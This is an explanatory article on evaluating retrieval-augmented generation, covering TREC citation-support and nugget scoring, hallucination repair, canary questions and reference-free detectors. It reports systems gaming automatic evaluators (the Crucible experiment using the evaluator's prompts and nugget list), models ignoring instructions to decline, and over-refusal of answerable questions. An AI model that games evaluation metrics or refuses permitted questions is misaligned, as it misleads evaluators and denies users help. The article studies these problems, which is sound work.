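A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, each typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. The assessors and GPT-4o checked only the first citation, because the organisers preferred to cover more questions rather than check more citations per sentence.

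Weighted precision is therefore less informative than it appears. A system that put one good citation first and 19 irrelevant ones after it would lose nothing, even though Thakur and colleagues describe the metric as a penalty for citing too much. The score would not reflect how a user who followed the other 19 links would judge the answer.

The rule can also penalise a sentence that combines sources. Suppose the four-day-week assistant had written "Sales per employee rose 3%, but support waiting times rose from 4 to 6 minutes" and cited both passages. The two passages together support the whole sentence, but the first covers only sales, so the grade would be partial support. The assistant could get full support by splitting the sentence in two, or by leaving out the waiting times.

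This is a particular disadvantage for open-ended questions, because a good answer often has to weigh one source against another. The sentence about Mayer had three citations and was graded as partially supported based on the first. The grade doesn't show whether the other two passages supported the rest of the sentence.

### Why rankings agree when single labels don't

TREC's main purpose is to compare systems, so the organisers also checked whether GPT-4o ranked the 45 runs in the same order as the assessors. They used Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of runs and counts how many the two rankings put in the same order:

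tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones have a tau of about 0. When the assessors worked from scratch, tau was 0.884 for weighted precision and 0.892 for weighted recall. A tau of 0.884 means GPT-4o and the assessors put about 94% of the pairs of runs in the same order, although they agreed on only 56% of individual labels.

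Part of the explanation is that GPT-4o scored nearly every run higher than the assessors did. Based on the published percentages, its labels averaged about 0.11 points higher than theirs. Adding 0.11 to every run's score would not change the ranking.

Averaging explains much of the rest. Besides this overall upward bias, the gap between GPT-4o's points and the assessor's varied from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. Each run had about 150 graded pairs, so if the errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 0.39 / √150, or about 0.03. The runs' precision scores ranged from below 0.15 to 0.79, so errors of that size would only reverse the order of runs that were already close. The true standard deviation of the average is probably somewhat higher than 0.03, because errors on the same question are likely to be related.

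A single answer had only about seven graded sentences, so its score has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Agreement was therefore much weaker when Thakur and colleagues compared the scores of individual answers, with a tau of 0.47 for precision and 0.54 for recall. GPT-4o can help an organiser rank systems, but its score for a single answer is much less useful to someone reading that answer.

When assessors saw GPT-4o's label, agreement on labels rose from 56% to 72%, but tau for the ranking fell to 0.792 for precision and 0.822 for recall. Tau may have fallen because the assessors completed only 14 questions in this condition, which left fewer labels to average.

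A high tau also doesn't guarantee the right choice between two similar systems. The assessors, working from scratch, gave the GPT-4o baseline slightly higher precision than the Command R+ baseline, 0.654 against 0.642. As a judge, GPT-4o reversed the order, giving its own answers 0.741 and Command R+'s 0.778. On the 14 questions with visible labels, GPT-4o ranked the assessors' top run fifth.

Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auto-Judge* that a judge may favour answers written by the same or a similar model. GPT-4o did not do so with the baselines, but one pair of runs is too little to rule out the problem.

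### Longer questions in 2025

For the second year of the track, the organisers replaced the short search queries with 105 "narratives", requests of two or three sentences that cover several subjects. A language model wrote the narratives from groups of related queries. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks about the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports. Answers could be up to 400 words.

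The grades and formulas stayed the same, and the assessors again checked only the first citation. They graded support for 17 of the narratives. An open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, replaced GPT-4o as the automatic judge.

In the assessors' scoring, the best run had a weighted precision and recall of 0.84, the middle run had a recall of about 0.41, and several runs scored below 0.1. These results do not show whether systems had improved since 2024, because the questions and most of the systems were different.

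GPT-OSS 120B also gave higher scores than the assessors did, including 0.95 for the best run. The difference varied from run to run. One run's precision rose only from 0.78 to 0.82, while another's rose from 0.49 to 0.80, which moved it from 17th place to 6th when ranked by recall. The rankings were still similar overall. Upadhyay and colleagues describe tau as high, and the recall scores they list for individual runs imply a value of about 0.84.

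They do not report how often GPT-OSS 120B and the assessors chose the same support grade, so we can't tell whether agreement on single labels has improved since GPT-4o's 56%. Their results for a related task are a reason not to assume it has. When GPT-OSS 120B graded the relevance of passages on a five-point scale, it matched the assessors only 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21, and this was the highest agreement of all the automatic submissions. Yet a group of models that included it ranked the search systems in much the same order as the assessors did.

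Rankings can differ even between two automatic judges. Farzi and colleagues tested a support judge on RAGTIME, another TREC track, which covers multilingual reports. The track's official support scores also come from a language model. Their judge used the same kind of prompt but a slightly older version of Llama and a different way of averaging, and tau between the two rankings was only 0.465. A high tau for one judge on one track therefore doesn't guarantee a high tau for another judge or track.

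An uninformative answer can also get a high support score. One sentence in the sport example said that the social impact of sport is "multi-faceted" and listed the subjects the user had asked about. It told the user almost nothing new, but it received full support from an outline covering some of those subjects. The run with the best support scores in 2025 came last of the 20 that assessors graded by hand using nugget scoring, which measures how many essential facts an answer includes.

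## Lists of essential facts: measuring what an answer leaves out

An answer can get a perfect support score and still omit most of what the user needed. Developers face the same problem when they repair hallucinations, because the simplest repair is to delete unsupported text. In August 2026, Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deletion with two gentler repairs, measuring how much text was left and how faithful it was.

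### Repairing 916 flagged answers

The researchers took the 916 RAGTruth test responses that their detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. A language model compared each claim with its source text and estimated the probability that the source supported it. For 3,014 claims the estimate was below 0.5, and the researchers repaired these in three ways:

- Deletion removed the claim.
- Extraction replaced the claim with the most similar piece of source text, or deleted it if the replacement failed a check.
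- Rewriting had a smaller language model correct the claim, with extraction and then deletion as fallbacks.

According to one summary, a woman was arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both facts, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Three LLM judges then labelled a response hallucinated if they found any text in it that the source did not support:

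| | Original | Deletion | Extraction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinated, according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucinated, according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Original length kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order. Deletion lowered the hallucination rate most but kept the least text, and rewriting did the reverse. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the judges agreed poorly (kappas from 0.07 to 0.48) and Gemma flagged almost everything.

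The amount of text kept is also a crude measure of what readers lose. In one case, extraction replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a complaint about its menu, and this counted as text kept. Some deleted claims were probably fine. The repairs changed 84% of the responses that RAGTruth labels as clean, although those labels miss many errors. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired responses were complete or useful, so the results can't show which repair is best for readers.

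### Why saying less improves a faithfulness score

Evaluators often calculate faithfulness as the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims in the answer. Omitted facts don't affect this score. If the four-day-week assistant answered only "Sales per employee rose 3%", it would score 1 out of 1. Adding the waiting times could not raise the score, and a mistake in them would lower it. A system can therefore improve its score by making only the safest claims. This effect is stronger when one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, as it did for the legal tools and in the repair experiment.

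*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) attributes at least part of the higher faithfulness of concise answers to their length, so it also reports scores adjusted for length. The adjustment makes comparisons fairer but doesn't show whether a short answer left out anything important.

To measure omissions directly, an evaluator needs a list of every relevant fact. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) had six language models explain tactical decisions in Formula 1 races from timing data. The data determine every relevant fact, such as the lap on which a driver changed tyres, so Santillana could calculate both recall (the share of relevant facts stated) and precision (the share of claims that were right).

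In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but stated only 46% of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, 0.82, but stated 84% of the facts and had the highest F1. This was the most extreme result in the study, and Grok's lead in precision was only 0.001. In English, the most precise model ranked second of six on F1. Asking for complete answers did not reliably improve recall. When Santillana prompted five of the models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

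For a question such as whether fasting helps people with diabetes, someone has to decide what belongs on the list of essential facts, because no system automatically records every relevant fact.

### How nugget evaluation works

A nugget is a short essential fact that a good answer should contain. TREC assessors first used lists of nuggets in 2003, for questions that asked for a definition or description. A list of nuggets is more flexible than a reference answer, because answers that differ in wording, order and emphasis can still contain the same facts.

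Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the method for the TREC 2024 RAG track. It has four steps:

1. Assessors or a language model pick out the passages that are at least related to the question.
2. They extract nuggets from those passages. In the automatic version, GPT-4o goes through the passages and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each between 1 and 12 words long.
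3. They mark each nugget as "vital", meaning that a good answer must include it, or "okay", meaning that it is useful but not essential. The automatic version then keeps the 20 most important.
4. They read each system's answer and decide whether each nugget is fully present, partly present or absent. The wording doesn't have to match.

The main score counts only vital nuggets and gives no credit for partial matches:

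strict vital score = vital nuggets fully present / all vital nuggets

One question in the track was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". A system answered that they captured people inland and supplied them to European traders for economic benefit, and that their involvement was crucial to the trade. GPT-4o graded the answer against a list that included these five nuggets:

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
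|---|---|---|
| African rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Fully |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Their involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Fully |
| Their trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partly |

If these five nuggets were the whole list, the strict vital score would be 2/4, or 0.50, and the score over all nuggets would be 2/5, or 0.40. The answer gets no credit for the third nugget, presumably because it mentions economic benefits but not firearms. Half credit for partial matches would raise the vital score to 0.63.

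### Automatic and human scores at TREC 2024

To test the automatic version, Pradeep and colleagues compared it with human grading of 45 runs on 56 questions. For 36 of the questions, assessors edited a list drafted by GPT-4o, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20, they wrote the list from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per question. Assessors then checked all the answers by hand. In the fully automatic version, language models selected the passages, wrote the lists and checked the answers.

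The automatic scores ranked the systems much as the assessors did. Kendall's tau for the strict vital score was 0.887 on the questions with edited lists and 0.727 on those with lists written from scratch. Some of the difference arises because fewer questions had lists written from scratch, since tau fell to 0.826 on a subset of 20 questions with edited lists. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the drafts may also have influenced the assessors who edited them. If so, tau was higher on those questions partly because the automatic and edited lists both came from GPT-4o.

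Agreement was much weaker on individual questions, where the average tau ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 depending on the type of list and score. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the automatic version is not good enough to diagnose individual answers.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from the lists themselves. When GPT-4o only checked answers against lists that assessors had edited, the average tau for the strict vital score rose from 0.49 to 0.66. This could also save people a lot of work, because they would write each list once and GPT-4o would check it against every system's answer.

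GPT-4o also graded differently from the assessors. On the edited lists, it marked 19% of nuggets as partly present and 27% as fully present, while the assessors marked 7% as partly present and 36% as fully present. Its strict scores were lower because strict scoring gives no credit for partial matches.

### Longer requests in 2025

In 2025, assessors graded 20 runs by hand on 22 of the longer requests, using edited lists. The best run had a strict vital score of 0.39, so on average it omitted or only partly covered about three fifths of the vital nuggets. The run with the best support scores came last, with a strict vital score of 0.06.

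Upadhyay and colleagues also divided each request into subtopics and counted a subtopic as covered if the answer fully included at least one of its nuggets. The best run covered 70% of subtopics. This measure is lenient. In the request about sport, an answer could cover "athlete compensation issues" just by stating that athletes' pay is unequal and controversial.

GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o for checking the answers, and this time the model scored the answers more leniently than the assessors did. Using the same edited lists, it gave all 20 runs higher strict vital scores, by about 0.09 on average. A correction worked out for one model may therefore not suit the next.

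### Reports from news in four languages

In the RAGTIME track, systems write English reports from about four million news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes to nugget scoring.

Each nugget is a question with a list of acceptable answers. This design comes from *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024). It suits a multilingual collection because sources may express the same fact differently. For example, "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" can have both "305 feet" and "93 meters" as answers, while a list of statements might count them as two nuggets. Without help from a language model, assessors translated the important facts into English and then wrote about 16 questions per request, along with their answers.

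The second change is to count a nugget only if the sentence containing it has adequate citations, so a system gets no credit for a correct fact that its sources don't support. But every cited article must support the whole sentence by itself, so a sentence that combines facts from two articles gets no credit if neither article contains both facts.

Under these rules, the best systems covered only about 23% of the nuggets in reports of up to 2,000 characters. The true figure may be higher, because an error in distributing the work meant that assessors never labelled about a third of the pairs of a sentence and its cited article. GPT-5 Mini labelled those pairs instead, and the resulting coverage scores were almost the same as if it had rejected all of them.

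The automatic evaluator, which used Llama 3 and the same human-written nuggets as the assessors, gave much higher scores than they did. One baseline run scored 0.50 with the automatic evaluator and 0.23 with the assessors. Tau between the two rankings was 0.55 for nugget coverage, well below the figures from the 2024 RAG track. Using human-written nuggets evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's grades will match those of human assessors.

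### False claims and disputed facts

Nugget scores measure what is missing, so they don't penalise a false claim. Suppose the list for the four-day week has two vital nuggets: sales per employee rose 3%, and waiting times rose from 4 to 6 minutes. An answer that gives only the sales figure scores 1/2, and so does one that gives the sales figure and then claims that waiting times fell. Mayfield and colleagues point out that nugget scoring treats a contradiction like any other text that matches no nugget. Evaluators therefore need a test of faithfulness or support as well, and RAGTIME reports both.

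Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggests adding "avoid" nuggets, which lower the score of any answer that contains them. An evaluator could list "waiting times fell" as a nugget to avoid. This works for errors the evaluator can predict, such as common misconceptions, but a model can invent details that nobody thought to list.

Deciding what counts as essential is harder. Mayfield and colleagues recommend treating nuggets "as opinion, not fact", because reasonable people will choose different ones. They want the person who wrote the request to judge what belongs in the report, and advise against penalising an accurate, well-cited sentence just because it matches no nugget.

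Which facts are essential also depends on who is asking. RAGTIME requests include the user's background, and some requests appear with two different backgrounds. A sales director might consider the 3% rise in sales vital and the waiting times merely useful. An answer with only the sales figure would then get a strict vital score of 1.0. The head of customer support might consider both facts vital, and the same answer would then score 0.5.

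On a contested question, the list also determines which viewpoints an answer must include. Suppose a nugget is the question "What does the evidence show about fasting and diabetes?" and its two acceptable answers are "Fasting can reduce insulin requirements" and "People with diabetes should avoid fasting." RAGTIME accepted any one answer for every nugget in 2025, so a report that gave only one side would have received full credit. An evaluator who wants both sides has to require both answers or write a separate nugget for each.

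Automation could remove a viewpoint before any grading. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes nuggets of this kind from retrieved documents. The system can require all the answers to a question, which would help here, but in an earlier step a language model deletes answers that seem implausible or contradict the others. This is sensible if one source has the wrong height for the Statue of Liberty, but on a disputed medical question it could delete the minority position. One method that Li and colleagues considered for choosing the final nuggets also favours facts that appear in many documents, which would further disadvantage less common views.

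### When systems and evaluators use the same model

If a language model writes the nuggets, a RAG system built on a similar model may choose the same facts. The evaluator would then score the answer highly because the two models make similar choices, whether or not the answer helps the user. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues described an early form of this circularity in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023). A model that judges whether documents are relevant could also retrieve and rank them. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), by Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, argues that there is no fundamental difference between judging relevance and ranking documents. If a developer uses the judge to choose a system's results, the judge will score them highly.

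High correlations in past evaluations do not rule this out. Li and colleagues cite Clarke and Dietz's reanalysis of a comparison between automatic and manual assessment, in which tau was 0.89 across 75 systems but only 0.51 among the top 20. Weak systems are easy to tell apart from good ones, so including many of them raises the correlation. The correlation may also be lower for future systems if their developers build them around the judge.

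In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a system could gain. They built Crucible, a RAG system that writes its own list of nuggets and then looks for sentences that address them. They ran it on 19 report requests for which assessors had written nuggets without a language model. Crucible and the automatic evaluator that scored the reports both used Llama 3.3.

Crucible's citation score rose by 18–20% when the researchers let it filter its sentences with the evaluator's citation prompt. Replacing its nuggets with the assessors' list raised nugget recall by 44–59%. With both the prompts and the list, Crucible could score between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures, including nugget recall and citation support.

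Even a system that hasn't been given the list can guess some of its nuggets. In a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible wrote a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff, and the assessors' list included the same question. Having people write the list therefore doesn't keep it secret if its contents are predictable.

It is less clear how much of the gain is false. Asking which facts matter and removing badly cited sentences are reasonable ways to improve a report. The researchers themselves compared two of the reports, one from the basic system and one written with inside knowledge, and could not agree on which had more relevant facts. Results from TREC 2025 give better evidence that the automatic scores were inflated. In RAGTIME, filtering with the evaluator's prompt raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the different versions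 of the system scored almost the same, from 0.97 to 0.99. In the RAG track, human assessors gave versions of the system weighted precision scores from 0.59 to 0.80. The two tracks set different tasks, so this comparison is only rough.

### Keeping people in nugget writing

Mayfield and colleagues respond to circularity by requiring people to create the evaluation data, even if a model does the scoring. Dietz similarly proposes that people decide what matters and a model finds it in the answers. She objects to having people correct a model's draft, because they tend to accept what they see. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues did this when they adopted a model's suggested themes. TREC's assessors spent about an hour editing each draft list, so they probably did not approve nuggets without thinking. But someone can improve every item in a draft and still not notice that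 a whole viewpoint is missing.

In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads answers from several anonymous systems in random order, highlights important passages or makes notes, and decides how important each point is. A language model then turns the notes into clearly worded nuggets. The expert can see which answers each nugget would match and change the wording if the nugget matches too many or too few. Dietz doesn't report an experiment comparing these lists with lists made in other ways.

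In the prototype, the expert starts from the systems' answers, so a fact that all of them omitted may never reach the list. Assessors who read the source documents are more likely to notice such a fact, if the search found the right documents.

Even when people write the nuggets, a model still matches them to the answers, and a developer can exploit this by using the same model and prompts. Dietz, Li and colleagues therefore recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit their systems to a platform that keeps the nuggets and prompts hidden. Li and colleagues also recommend writing the nuggets with a model from a different family than the one used in the RAG system. The two models are then less likely to choose the same facts for the same reasons, although models from different companies may still share blind spots.

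## Questions whose answer is missing from the documents

To write a list of nuggets, someone has to decide what a good answer contains. An evaluator can avoid that decision by asking a question that the documents can't answer. Suppose the manager asks the four-day-week assistant how many days of sick leave employees took during the trial, and the firm has no record of this. The evaluator doesn't know the number either, but knows that the assistant should abstain.

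In August 2026, do Rosario and colleagues compared three commercial RAG products using such questions, which they call knowledge-gap canaries. In this section, any answer to a canary, even a true one, counts as a hallucination because nothing in the knowledge base supports it.

### Checking that the answer is absent

Do Rosario and colleagues started with SimpleQA-Verified, a public set of 1,000 short factual questions with one correct answer each. They collected one web page per question, loaded the same 1,000 pages into every product, and checked whether each page contained the answer. Eighteen pages did not, and they kept those 18 questions as canaries instead of finding better pages.

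They mostly describe checking the page collected for each question, so it is less clear how carefully they searched the other 999. If one of those contained the answer, a product that found it would lose points unfairly.

Dates provide stronger evidence that an answer is missing. For *DeclineCraft* (2026), Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro took the wiki for the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025 and used a language model to write questions about features whose pages appeared later. They reviewed the questions against the older wiki and kept 300. They also tested whether models could answer the questions without retrieval, in case a model had seen the newer pages in training.

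It is hard to confirm that a large web collection lacks an answer, because nobody can read all of it. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generated questions from recent outside articles and used a language model to confirm that the ten most relevant chunks in the collection did not answer them. This shows that one search failed to find the answer, but another might succeed.

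### Three products and 18 canaries

The products were OpenAI's file search with GPT-5.4, Google's File Search with Gemini 3 Flash, and CustomGPT.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Each product answered the 1,000 questions three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product. A small language model separated answers from abstentions, and three LLM judges from different companies marked the answers against the references. The judges were unanimous 98.9% of the time.

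| Product | Accuracy | Abstentions | Accuracy when it answered | Canary trials answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 |

The products were about equally accurate when they answered, but Gemini answered almost every canary. The other two differed by only one canary, four against three, which is too small a difference to mean anything. The 54 trials repeat the same 18 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 54 separate questions would be.

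CustomGPT.ai usually abstained when its search returned nothing, which explains 258 of its 289 abstentions on ordinary questions. Google's search attached passages to almost every request, and Gemini answered whether or not they were useful, even though the researchers had instructed it to rely on the knowledge base and given it wording for declining. OpenAI's product received the same instruction, but CustomGPT.ai didn't receive the part about declining because its platform doesn't accept an instruction with each request.

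### Parametric leakage

Gemini's answers were correct in 33 of the 53 canary trials it attempted. According to do Rosario and colleagues, such answers come from parametric leakage, in which a model answers from its training instead of from the documents. This explanation is plausible for public facts, but they did not run Gemini without retrieval to confirm it.

An accuracy test on public facts doesn't reveal leakage because a remembered answer scores the same as one found in the documents. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the questions from three popular tests without any documents. It answered 50%, 63% and 75% of them correctly, so much of a RAG system's score on these tests could come from memory.

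The researchers then replaced the people, places and other entities in both the questions and the documents with unfamiliar ones, but kept the reasoning the same. They discarded any new question that a model could still answer without the documents. GPT-5's scores without documents fell to 1%, 11% and 14%.

A firm's private records are more like these altered tests than the originals, but Do Rosario and colleagues tested only public facts.

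### Penalising wrong and unsupported answers

Ordinary accuracy gives 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is also true in RAG whenever a search fails to settle the question. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each mistake.

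Do Rosario and colleagues use the same idea:

Q = share of correct answers − k × share of wrong answers

Abstentions score 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds k / (k + 1). The researchers chose k = 4, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 80%. Any answer to a canary also loses 4 points, even if correct. The researchers did not tell the products about the penalty, so Q measures how cautious the products were as sold.

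The penalty reverses the order of Gemini and OpenAI:

| | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.968 | 0.948 |
| Wrong answers | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Correct − 4 × wrong | 0.848 | 0.872 |
| Deduction for correct canary answers | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| Q | 0.793 | 0.862 |

Each correct canary answer scores −4 instead of +1, a deduction of 5 points. Gemini gave 33 such answers in 3,000 responses, and OpenAI gave 6.

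Across the 3,000 responses, OpenAI finished about 207 points ahead of Gemini. Gemini lost 212 points on the 18 canary questions and OpenAI lost 48, a difference of 164 points that accounts for about four fifths of the gap. Without these deductions, OpenAI would still have led by about 43 points. The final gap narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance.

The order can depend on k as well. With k = 1, OpenAI leads Gemini by 0.925 to 0.916 only because of the canary rule. If correct canary answers earned a point, Gemini would lead by 0.938 to 0.929. With k = 9, Gemini also falls behind CustomGPT.ai. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and k should probably be higher for a medical assistant than for a trivia app.

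### Are the retrieved passages sufficient?

For ordinary questions, an evaluator can check whether the retrieved passages contain enough information for an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from them. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether that answer is correct, so this test needs no reference answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with the definition and one example, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

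Passages can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), Chen, Hua and Xiao told twelve open-weight models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions whose passages were insufficient, and some refused to answer more than a quarter of the questions whose passages were sufficient.

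The three researchers also built a detector that reads only the question and the passages, before the system writes an answer. Given one case where the passages were sufficient to answer the question and one where they were not, it scored the sufficient case higher about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a frontier model.

Badly chosen test questions can make it look easy to detect that a passage lacks the answer. On one dataset, counting how many of a question's words appeared in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones in 99% of pairs. When people wrote the unanswerable questions about the same passage, the figure fell to 57%, close to chance. An unanswerable test question on a subject that the knowledge base never mentions is therefore a weak test.

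A system shouldn't always abstain when the retrieved passages are insufficient. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses between two options, and in others the model supplied a missing fact from memory. A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence.

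This definition doesn't suit contested questions well, because it treats inconclusive or contradictory passages as insufficient. The conflicting sources on fasting and diabetes would probably count as insufficient, although a system could use them to write a good answer that explains the disagreement.

### Over-refusal and unfounded denials

Evaluators also measure over-refusal, the share of answerable questions that a system declines, because a system that always abstained would pass every canary and be useless. For *RefusalBench* (2025), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues altered answerable questions and their passages to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. On short-answer questions, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of those it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones.

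Training a model to abstain can have the same effect. In DeclineCraft, one such model abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on what the system is for. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models of about 7 billion parameters only irrelevant passages, and the models often refused questions they could have answered correctly from memory. The researchers count this as over-refusal, but Do Rosario and colleagues would count the same refusals as correct.

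A response can also deny the question's premise without good reason. The Minecraft wiki first described copper horse armor in July 2025, after the cut-off date. When asked how much protection the armor gives, one model replied that the game had no such item, so it would provide 0 armor points. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro mark this as a failure, because an item missing from old documents may still exist.

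Across the 27 models tested, correct abstention averaged 17.1% without retrieval and 56.4% after a single search. It fell to 46.4% when the models could request more searches, while accuracy on answerable questions barely improved. Extra searches may return more passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

### When the passages contain part of the answer

Passages often contain part of an answer, but canaries treat it as either present or absent. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a question about which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader category. Passages like this reduced abstention by 13.8 percentage points compared with passages that mentioned neither, and about half of the extra answers were wrong.

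The models were small, and the multiple-choice test did not include the broader disease as an option. A real assistant could answer "hyperlipidemia", which would be faithful and might be all the user needs.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) warns that a test that rewards only abstention does not distinguish a partial answer that states its gaps from one that wrongly appears complete. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) measured this difference with three-part questions, grading each part separately when the supplied material covered only some of them.

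Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts. The rate fell to zero when Mohammadi added one sentence telling it to answer only from the material and to say which parts the material did not cover. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 90% to 6%. Instructions were much less effective for Gemini in the canary study and for the models that Chen, Hua and Xiao tested. Mohammadi's pilot had only 30 cases, and the gaps in them may have been easier to notice.

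A faithfulness score can also penalise a system for saying that it doesn't have the answer. Mohammadi scored 20 answers with Ragas, a popular set of automatic RAG metrics. None got full marks for faithfulness, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. One reason is that Ragas treats "I don't have that information" as a claim that the passages do not support.

### True answers from memory and open-ended questions

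Some users would welcome Gemini's 33 correct canary answers, but Gemini also gave 20 wrong ones. Even if correct answers earned points, the total would be 33 − 4 × 20 = −47 with k = 4, and 13 with k = 1. An assistant could reduce the risk by stating that an answer did not come from the documents, so that the user knows to check it, though the answer would still violate the canary rule.

Abstaining on canaries may not predict how faithful a system is when the documents contain relevant evidence, because canaries do not test whether a model reads that evidence correctly. In Do Rosario and colleagues' study, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers to ordinary questions cited sources, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved passages attached.

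A model that abstains correctly on simple tasks may not do so on harder ones. Muhamed and colleagues counted a refusal as correct only if the model also gave the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet refused correctly 73.0% of the time on short questions with one document, but 36.1% of the time on complex questions with several documents.

Mohammadi's results suggest that a model can abstain well and still overstate its evidence. With the added instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied answers for almost none of the parts that the material did not cover, yet a stronger judge found unsupported additions in 17% of the parts that it did cover. In one typical error, the model answered with an unqualified "No" when asked whether job sites allow bots, although the material stated only that many prohibit them.

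The four-day-week assistant could make the same kind of mistake. It might correctly decline to answer the question about sick leave, then cite the 3% rise in sales as proof that the trial succeeded.

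## Six RAG applications: comparing detectors that need no reference answer

Canaries test a RAG system on questions the evaluator has prepared. Once people are using the system, its developers also want a warning when an answer is probably wrong. Users' questions come without reference answers, so developers can use a detector that takes only the question, the retrieved passages and the system's answer.

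Sardana and Mueller (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, compared five detectors that need no reference answer on six datasets. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination, so they are testing for factual correctness. Cleanlab, the company that makes one of the detectors, published the comparison on its own website.

### How the five detectors work

The simplest detector is an LLM judge. The developer asks a language model how confident it is that the answer is correct, often on a scale of 1 to 5. As with the 900 short answers, the rating can depend heavily on the prompt.

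Prometheus 2 is a judge trained specifically for grading. The user supplies a rubric describing what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the model writes feedback before choosing a score. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained it on examples that included a reference answer, which they consider crucial for matching human scores. Sardana and Mueller ran it without one, which may have hurt its results.

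Lynx, from Patronus AI, is a version of Llama 3 trained to reason about an answer and then return PASS or FAIL. HHEM, from Vectara, is a classifier that works like an NLI model and estimates the probability that the answer is consistent with the passages. Sardana and Mueller got better results when they added the question to the passages.

Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) is a procedure that works with any language model. It combines the model's own rating of the answer, the agreement between several sampled answers, and the probabilities the model assigns.

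| Detector | Output | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | A rating, such as 1 to 5 | One call to a language model |
| Prometheus 2 | Written feedback and a score from 1 to 5 | Hosting a large model (8x7B) |
| Lynx | Reasoning, then PASS or FAIL | Hosting a model with 70 billion parameters |
| HHEM | A probability from 0 to 1 | Hosting a classifier |
| TLM | A score from 0 to 1 | Extra model calls for each answer |

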